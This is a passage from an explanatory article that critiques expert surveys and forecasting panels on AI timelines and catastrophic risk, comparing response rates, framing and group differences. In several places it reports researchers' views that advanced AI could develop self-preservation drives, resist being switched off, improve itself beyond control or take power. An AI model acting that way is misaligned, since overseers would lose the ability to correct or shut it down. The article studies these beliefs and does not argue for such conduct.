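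Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" that did not specify how AI would cause it. Grace answered that at least one survey should establish whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. That justifies asking the question but does not make it less vague. One of the question's three versions named a rough cause, humans losing control of advanced AI, and it produced the highest median, so more detail would not necessarily have lowered the estimates.

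Mitchell was invited but did not respond because she generally ignores strangers' requests to do work. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people and those keen to make themselves heard. The citation data support her about junior people, although their presence made little difference to the risk results. Her complaint about the missing ethics conferences is harder to answer, because no analysis of the existing respondents can show what people who publish at those conferences would have said. They might well be more concerned about discrimination and less about extinction.

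Other critics pointed to the research's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has also received support from other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on existential risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think.

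In the FAQ, AI Impacts also says that funding for such work is easy to find, so nobody needs to please a funder, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to respondents to reduce bias. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that someone bought the results, but it doesn't address the concern that funders choose which questions get asked. With different backers, respondents might have spent the same 16 minutes on questions about discrimination or surveillance. The best protection against a slanted analysis is that Grace and colleagues registered their plans in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so critics can redo the work.

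### The same tests for the UCL and AAAI surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues have a point of view too. They study the social side of technology, and they say the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of more immediate ones. They found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, and they present this as "a corrective" to that focus. Allowing only one answer also favors their view, because it leaves out researchers who worry about existential risk but worry more about something else.

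Nonresponse could distort their survey more than the one they criticise. They emailed 99,516 people, paid nobody and offered the questionnaire only in English. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, or 5.3% of those emailed, compared with 13.2% for Grace and colleagues. About 126 people named existential risk. If we assume nothing about those who gave no answer, the share of everyone emailed who would name it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

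AI Impacts is right that the UCL team did little to measure this bias. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Two of AI Impacts' other criticisms, made before the team's 2026 paper, are weaker. One was that the team had not been transparent about how it chose whom to survey, but the paper names the archive, subject headings and dates it used. The other was that the team had excluded 20% of completed surveys, but the paper says the team kept only those in which the respondent had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

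O'Donovan and colleagues had predicted that researchers' opinions would differ markedly from the public's, but found that the two groups largely agreed about the harms, so the results didn't simply follow the team's expectations. Two teams with opposite leanings also both found misinformation to be a more widespread worry than runaway AI, which is reassuring because neither team's leaning can easily explain a result they share.

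The AAAI survey is the hardest of the three to check. AAAI's description gives the number of people who answered (475) but not the number invited, so we can't calculate a response rate or even the widest possible range. Respondents also chose both whether to take part and which topics to answer questions on, and people with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to choose that topic.

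Two thirds of the respondents were academics, who have a reason to hope that scaling up current systems isn't enough to produce AGI. If it were, university researchers would have much less to contribute. The report notes that more and more researchers work for companies, where hardware is easier to get, and that this raises questions about the role of universities. The panel behind the report held a range of views, though. Dietterich sat on it, but so did Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent voice on AI's dangers, contributed to the chapter on AGI. The 76% who doubted that scaling would produce AGI may well reflect a common view among academics, but the published figures don't show how common it is in AAAI, let alone in the companies doing the scaling.

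## What do panels of forecasters add?

A one-off survey records people's opinions at one time. In a forecasting panel, the organizers question the same people more than once, ask for written reasons, and score the answers when the outcomes are known, using rules set in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has used this approach for AI twice, in a 2022 tournament and in a monthly panel that began in 2025.

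The typical expert on the newer panel thinks AI will probably outperform skilled professionals at desk work this century, but not this decade. The panel's answers also suggest that people disagree about how dangerous AI is partly because they disagree about how fast it will improve.

### How a panel works

If a survey asked whether AI would make a major contribution to mathematics by 2030, an optimist and a sceptic could both claim in 2030 to have been right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked instead whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The answer is "yes" only if the institute that offers the prizes reports a solution. If people did part of the work, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution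 was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. VentureBeat reported that AI systems helped to prove one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

Clear rules make it possible to pay prizes for accuracy. There are also prizes for the best written reasons, and experts on the panel get up to $2,000 a year for taking part. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, while the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey spent 16 minutes on far more questions.

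Because a panel asks the same people again, researchers can also compare each person's new answer with the old one and see whether opinions have changed. When the average changes between two surveys of different people, the cause could be a change in opinion or a difference in who replied.

Forecasts about 2100 still can't be checked in time to be useful. The institute hopes that people who are accurate about the next year or two will also be more accurate about the distant future, but there is little evidence yet on whether this holds for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that too few AI forecasts have come due to test whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

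### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it had 169 participants, split about evenly between experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of an earlier tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

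Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants therefore had a motive to persuade their opponents as well as to predict better than them.

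Months of argument did little to narrow the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The gap survived so much discussion that unfamiliarity with the other side's case can't explain it. Each group had some reason to discount the other. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting world events over fairly short periods, which doesn't prove they can judge a technology that does not exist yet. People who become experts on threats to humanity probably found those threats unusually plausible to begin with. Both groups later underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

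### Who sits on the expert panel?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has a broader membership than the tournament had. Murphy and colleagues wanted the kind of people whom policymakers would consult about AI, and they looked for them in four places:

- They found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers.
- They found economists through work on AI and technology, conference attendance and an existing panel of leading economists.
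- They found industry staff through contributions to leading models or jobs at well-funded AI companies.
- They found policy specialists at research institutes that work on AI.

They added people whom *TIME* magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and let those they had invited recommend others.

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Computer scientists are therefore fewer than a quarter of the "experts" in any newspaper report on this panel. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Murphy and colleagues weight the four expert groups equally and find that the groups' forecasts rarely differ by much.

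The panel has the same weakness as the surveys, because most of the people invited did not take part. Of the 4,013 people on the recruitment lists for the four groups, 280 (7%) completed a survey. The rate among industry staff was 3.5%. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented (28% of respondents but 14% of those invited), and employees of top AI labs were underrepresented (8% of respondents but 18% of those invited). Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the main results barely changed, though weighting can't show how the missing lab employees would have answered.

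The panel's most useful finding for a debate about consensus may be about doubt. Murphy and colleagues asked people for a range as well as a central forecast, which let them divide the total spread of opinion into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts

On the questions where the spread in forecasts could be broken down by source, 49% came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. So if every expert had the same central forecast, about half of the spread would remain.

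The written reasons show how people draw opposite conclusions about future AI progress from the same few years. One expert wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives no grounds for expecting rapid progress by 2030. Another called the same progress "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

### A "technology of the century"

The panel's best-known forecast uses statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected AI to be a technology of the century by 2040. On average, the experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least Level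 8 and a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026. The experts now gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That makes 70% for Level 8 or above.

Many of the same people answered both times, so the institute could tell that they had changed their minds. Over nine months of fast progress in AI, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

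"Technology of the century" is a forecast about impact. AI could transform society, as electricity did, while remaining worse than people at much of their work. Maria, who expects human-level AI only next century, could therefore choose Level 8 without contradicting herself.

In the same round, the panel answered a more direct question about AI that surpasses people. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

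The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median forecast, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the median answers gives a rough idea of the chances without the assumption:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

By this estimate, the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. That is about ten years later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, even though HLMI also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers. In the spring of 2026, not everyone who follows AI closely had come to expect AGI within a few years. This doesn't show that AI researchers have moved their dates back, because the panel's experts are a different group and were predicting the outcome of a vote as well as progress in AI.

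### Does the "average expert" disagree with the companies?

Gizmodo covered the panel's first results under the headline *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The article quoted company leaders including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk, who had put the chance that AI outdoes all humans combined by 2030 at 100%. Gizmodo reported that the experts gave that sort of rapid progress "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

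Murphy and colleagues had described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews, rarely solves hard problems | Helps teams make quick but incremental advances | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months |
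| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The forecasters predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each state best matched the progress made by then. The 23% is therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of that state.

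The two can differ a lot. If *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would recognise it, and *b* the share that would see rapid progress where there was none, the expected vote is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

One expert might see no chance of rapid progress but expect 23% of the panel to report it anyway, so she would answer 23%. Another might think rapid progress 40% likely, and expect 55% of the panel to report it if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. He would also answer about 23% (0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 2%). The expected vote always equals the probability only if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right.

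The paper itself first reported the 23% as a probability, so Gizmodo is hardly to blame for doing the same. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in the paper and its launch post after readers pointed out the mistake. Many panel members may have misread the question in the same way, so nobody can say exactly what the 23% measures. Murphy and colleagues worded the question oddly because they can score forecasts against a vote, whereas no outside authority will ever declare that progress was "rapid". They could also have asked each member for a plain probability.

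The headline has other problems. The question did not mention superintelligence, and the rapid scenario requires abilities that many definitions of AGI leave out, including robot plumbers and taxis that drive off-road. In their written reasons, participants agreed most about robotics as an obstacle. An expert who expected AI to beat every scientist and programmer by 2030, but robots to lag, might well have chosen "moderate". The company leaders also disagree with each other. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might come in the next five to ten years, and someone who shares that view could easily doubt that the rapid scenario will arrive by 2030.

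Even so, the headline was probably right about timing. The later question about AGI left out physical work and did ask for probabilities, and the median expert gave a date far later than Amodei's and Musk's. But the disagreement is only about timing. An expert who sees an 80% chance of AGI this century does not reject the idea that AI will surpass people at intellectual work.

### How dangerous would fast progress be?

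The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about major risks between 19 May and 10 June 2026 and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which would be over 800 million people today.

Unlike the outcomes in the AI Impacts survey, this one includes disasters from which humanity would recover and leaves out a future in which people lose control of the world to machines without dying in large numbers. The panel's percentages are therefore not an update of the 5% and 10% medians from 2023.

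The institute asked for the risk of an AI-related catastrophe twice, once on the assumption that progress up to 2030 is slow and once on the assumption that it is rapid. The median expert answered as follows:

| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | about 12 times |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 times |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 times |

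Optimists and pessimists on the panel explained the increase in much the same way. Faster progress, they said, leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would follow, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70%, and the public 35%.

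The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, such as war or a natural pandemic. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the total risk by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI. The institute then calculated AI's share of the total for each person, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

The share may change so much because the other dangers stay about the same and AI adds to them. Under rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the total of 15% leaves about 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which again leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians gives only an approximation.

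The panel's "slow" world covers slow progress caused by either technical difficulty or government restrictions, so the fivefold rise doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down. If the technology proved harder than people thought, AI would be weak for longer and less able to do harm. If governments held it back, the risk would depend on whether they could keep doing so and on who ignored the rules. The "slow" world is also slow only until 2030, so its 2% includes the chance that AI speeds up later.

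### How much of the disagreement is about speed?

Two people can agree on how dangerous each kind of future would be and still give very different overall risks. Suppose Maria and a colleague both accept the panel's medians for 2100, a 2% risk if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This example omits the moderate scenario to keep the arithmetic simple. Maria expects today's methods to stall, so she gives rapid progress a 5% chance, while her colleague gives it 90%.

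- Maria: 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%
- Her colleague: 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 2% = 9.2%

Her colleague's estimate is almost four times hers. They disagree only about how fast AI will improve, so arguing about whether it is dangerous would waste their time. A survey that asked each of them for a single probability of catastrophe would not show where they disagree.

Most of the panel disagrees less about speed than these two do. The middle half of the experts predicted that between 10% and 30% of the panel would choose "rapid". If we treat those answers as probabilities, which is only a loose approximation, the same calculation gives risks of 2.8% and 4.4%. Differences over speed might therefore make one typical panel member's risk estimate about one and a half times another's.

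Different expectations about the speed of AI progress also cannot explain the widest disagreements. Using these medians, someone certain of rapid progress would estimate 10%, and someone certain of slow progress would estimate 2%. Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near zero are both outside that range, so at least one of them must disagree with the panel about what powerful AI would do.

Forecasters disagree in this way even when they assume fast progress. METR (2025), a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran a small pilot with the institute. It asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI had reached certain milestones in speeding up its own development, and to predict the effects on society. METR ran the pilot because people draw different conclusions from the same measurements of AI's research ability. Some expect automating AI research to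 transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic.

Questions that begin with "if" also show which disagreements evidence could settle. By 2030 it will be clear how fast AI has improved, and Maria or her colleague will have to concede. Whether rapid progress carries a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100 will stay uncertain much longer, and even if no catastrophe happens by then, that won't prove the risk was low.

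In its tenth round, the panel turned to how rapid AI progress might improve people's health and wealth. Its forecasts included a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These experts expect very large benefits from rapid progress, though it is also the scenario in which they see the most danger.

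## Which research communities disagree, and why?

Averages from surveys and panels hide differences between the groups that answered. Staff at frontier labs tend to expect faster progress than university researchers do, and people who work on AI safety see far more danger than machine-learning researchers in general do. Hardly any of these comparisons use random samples, so it matters in each case how participants were recruited.

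### Frontier labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about the automation of AI research and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI develops a better one, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

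Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it dangerous because it would amplify all the other risks. In 17 of the interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it.

That 80% figure does not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops on similar subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and those who already took the subject seriously had more reason to accept. One participant, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

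Lab researchers and academics differed most over how hard it would be to build AI that can do research without supervision. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path, in which models become very good at coding, then at running machine-learning experiments, and finally at doing research on their own. Academics were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove.

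Participants most often doubted that AI could come up with good research ideas. Fifteen of them distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth researching, and they often expected the second to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre while a few matter enormously, and that experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. A model that learns from existing work learns what is typical, which doesn't help it identify the exceptional ideas.

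Where people worked did not determine their views. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while one lab researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden breakthrough. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, although technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Most sceptics accepted that AI could improve itself but doubted how fast it would happen.

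The comparison between the groups is fragile because one had only seven people and the other nine. Field and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions into categories. A single misread transcript would change the share in a category by 14 percentage points in the smaller group or 11 in the larger one.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry and academic respondents gave the same median on the extinction questions, so the result shouldn't be read as a gap between the two groups either. "Industry" can include anyone who does machine learning for a bank or a carmaker. If there is a divide, it is probably between a handful of companies and everyone else.

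### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic, one of those companies, put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by that year, compared with 5% of US workers.

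The public and Anthropic's staff had similar views of what AI can do today, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. But the staff reported saving more time with it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Different beliefs about time savings contributed most to that gap.

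In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the two groups reason about the economy in much the same way but have had different experiences of AI. That seems plausible. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic now work six times as many hours as its human employees.

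But experience at Anthropic may be a poor guide to other workplaces. Programming, unlike nursing, suits today's models unusually well. Many employees presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company, so employees may also have money at stake.

The survey compares a lab with the public, so it can't show how much labs and universities differ. Also, not all of a company's staff are researchers.

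### AI safety specialists

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people they had invited, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in that field and in AI safety. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median that conference authors gave for AI advances causing such an outcome in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

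Selection could produce most of this difference even if people at the summit know nothing that conference authors don't. The nine invented answers that showed how a mean can be three times the median were 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 75%. If only people who see at least a 10% risk chose to spend their careers on it, the last four would qualify, and their median is 25%. The match with the summit's figure is a coincidence, but the example shows that a group with a median of 5% can contain a subgroup with a median of 25%.

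The organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve special attention. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by some of the central figures behind those ideas, and then polled them. The organisers replied that guests' votes had decided which essays were most prominent, and that many guests had thought about these questions long before.

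The specialists could still be right. People who study pandemics probably worry about them more than other doctors do, and governments are right to consult them. But the 25% estimate comes from people who found the arguments convincing enough to work on the problem, so it doesn't show what an impartial group would conclude after equal study. Superforecasters, who spent months arguing with worried experts in 2022, still put the risk of extinction far lower.

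The 59 guests gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI, and 73% of them put it no later than 2035. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it that way. That standard is easier to meet than FAOL, which covers every occupation and for which conference authors gave 2116. The guests also answered more than two years after the conference authors did, so their earlier date reflects the easier standard and two more years of progress as well as the choice of guests. Several said they would have named an even earlier date if the question had left out physical jobs.

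"Permanent disempowerment" also meant different things to different guests. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Calling the 25% the group's P(doom) would count as disasters some outcomes that respondents could accept.

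### Machine-learning researchers and the safety literature

Before the interviews, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, published as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Around ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

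Respondents rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table gives six of them, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the mean rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing kinds of machine learning can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
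| People overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, while the safety researchers gave different ones. All three groups tended to think that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could simply switch such a system off.

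Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that an off switch would be enough, and that others exaggerate the danger. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own and wanted more caution.

The clusters are patterns of correlated answers, and many respondents don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the risk is 1% but often read that it is 50%.

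### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew terms from AI safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine that has to cure cancer and one that has to run a paper mill would both do better if nobody switched them off and if they had more money and computing power. Either could therefore resist a shutdown without hating people or caring about its own life.

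Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. In the detailed results, 21% knew it "well" or "a fair amount", about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. So more than 21% had heard of it, but most respondents knew nothing about an idea on which many arguments for AI risk depend.

People who knew these terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

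Field suggests that some of the scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Someone who has never heard the argument for why an AI might be hard to shut down has no reason to doubt that an off switch would work. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought a lot about the subject also gave higher probabilities of extinction.

The causation could also run the other way, with researchers who already worry about AI seeking out the safety literature and learning its vocabulary, while colleagues who find the worry silly read something else. People who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Similarly, testing researchers' vocabulary can't show whether the safety literature contains good evidence.

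The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers.

Some of the gap may come from safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and roughly four of them trusted the off switch. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers who all distrusted it, then four of the other 15, or 27%, trusted it. Excluding the safety researchers would shrink the gap with the remaining respondents from 26 points to 14, which could easily be chance in such a small sample.

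Field tried to test the effect of knowledge directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell on the risk that AI will pursue the wrong goals, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents' views barely changed, whichever text they read. This counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them. But the reading took less than five minutes, which is too short for most people to change their minds about anything important.

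For a better test, researchers could survey students before and after a compulsory university course on AI safety, and again a year later. Because everyone would have to take the course, worried students choosing it could not explain a rise in concern.

Sceptics could make a similar complaint about the most worried respondents, who were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. It isn't obvious which kind of knowledge is more useful for judging a machine that doesn't exist yet.

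### The objection from AI ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study the harm done by systems already in use, such as discrimination by hiring software. Many object to the priority that others give to the risk of extinction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, made this objection in 2023 in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

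This objection is partly about attention, because lawmakers' time and research budgets are limited. A hearing about rogue superintelligence may replace one about software that wrongly denies people benefits. The objection is also about responsibility, because a story in which the AI does the harm shifts blame away from the company that built and sold it. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" and not "evil AI destroying humanity".

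The argument about responsibility is good, but it applies to extinction too. If an AI killed millions of people, a company would still have built it. The argument about attention depends on facts that nobody in this dispute has settled. The AI Impacts survey showed that researchers seem able to worry about both.

Researchers also differ in their values. Investigators can document a wrongful arrest caused by a face-recognition error, whereas an estimate of extinction risk rests on argument. Someone who puts known victims first will rank these risks differently from someone who multiplies a small probability of extinction by eight billion lives, even if they agree on every fact.

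The two communities are closer on the concentration of power. At the February summit, 43 of the 59 guests wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On average, the guests leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI itself. Gebru and her co-authors also fear that a few people will control AI.

How many ethics researchers agree with Gebru is unknown, since the AI Impacts surveys left out their main conferences.

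### Asia, Europe and North America

The largest regional gap appeared in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the Asian group expected it only about 11 years earlier than everyone else, though they were also more worried about extinction.

These numbers are grouped by where researchers studied. Many researchers with a first degree from a Chinese or Indian university now work in the United States, so the numbers are weak evidence of opinion inside China.

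The little recent evidence from China itself suggests the opposite. Participants in the 2025 interviews who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, either do not think it is possible or think it is years away. The professor described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom.

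These reports don't necessarily contradict the surveys, because someone can expect machines to match people fairly soon and still doubt that they will then improve themselves explosively. The reports also reflect only a few people's impressions, and Field and colleagues call the international picture speculative. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions than the professor's description suggests. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence.

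### Foreign-policy and national-security professionals

Two groups of experts surveyed in 2026 know more about governments and weapons than about how AI models learn. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from people whom the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached through its members and partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. When asked who would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, 54% expected dozens of countries and organisations, and 46% expected only two or three.

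*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology. Of these, 87% had served in the US government. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, a year earlier than the guests at the safety summit did. Of the respondents, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to US national security.

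### What could explain the differences?

Lab staff have information that outsiders lack, because they use models before the public does and watch them improve. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember the objections of two and four years earlier and have seen them proved wrong. If this information gap is the main cause of the divide, academics should move towards the labs' view as stronger models come out. The large shift in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, fits that prediction. But the labs may stop releasing their best models. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected labs to release them.

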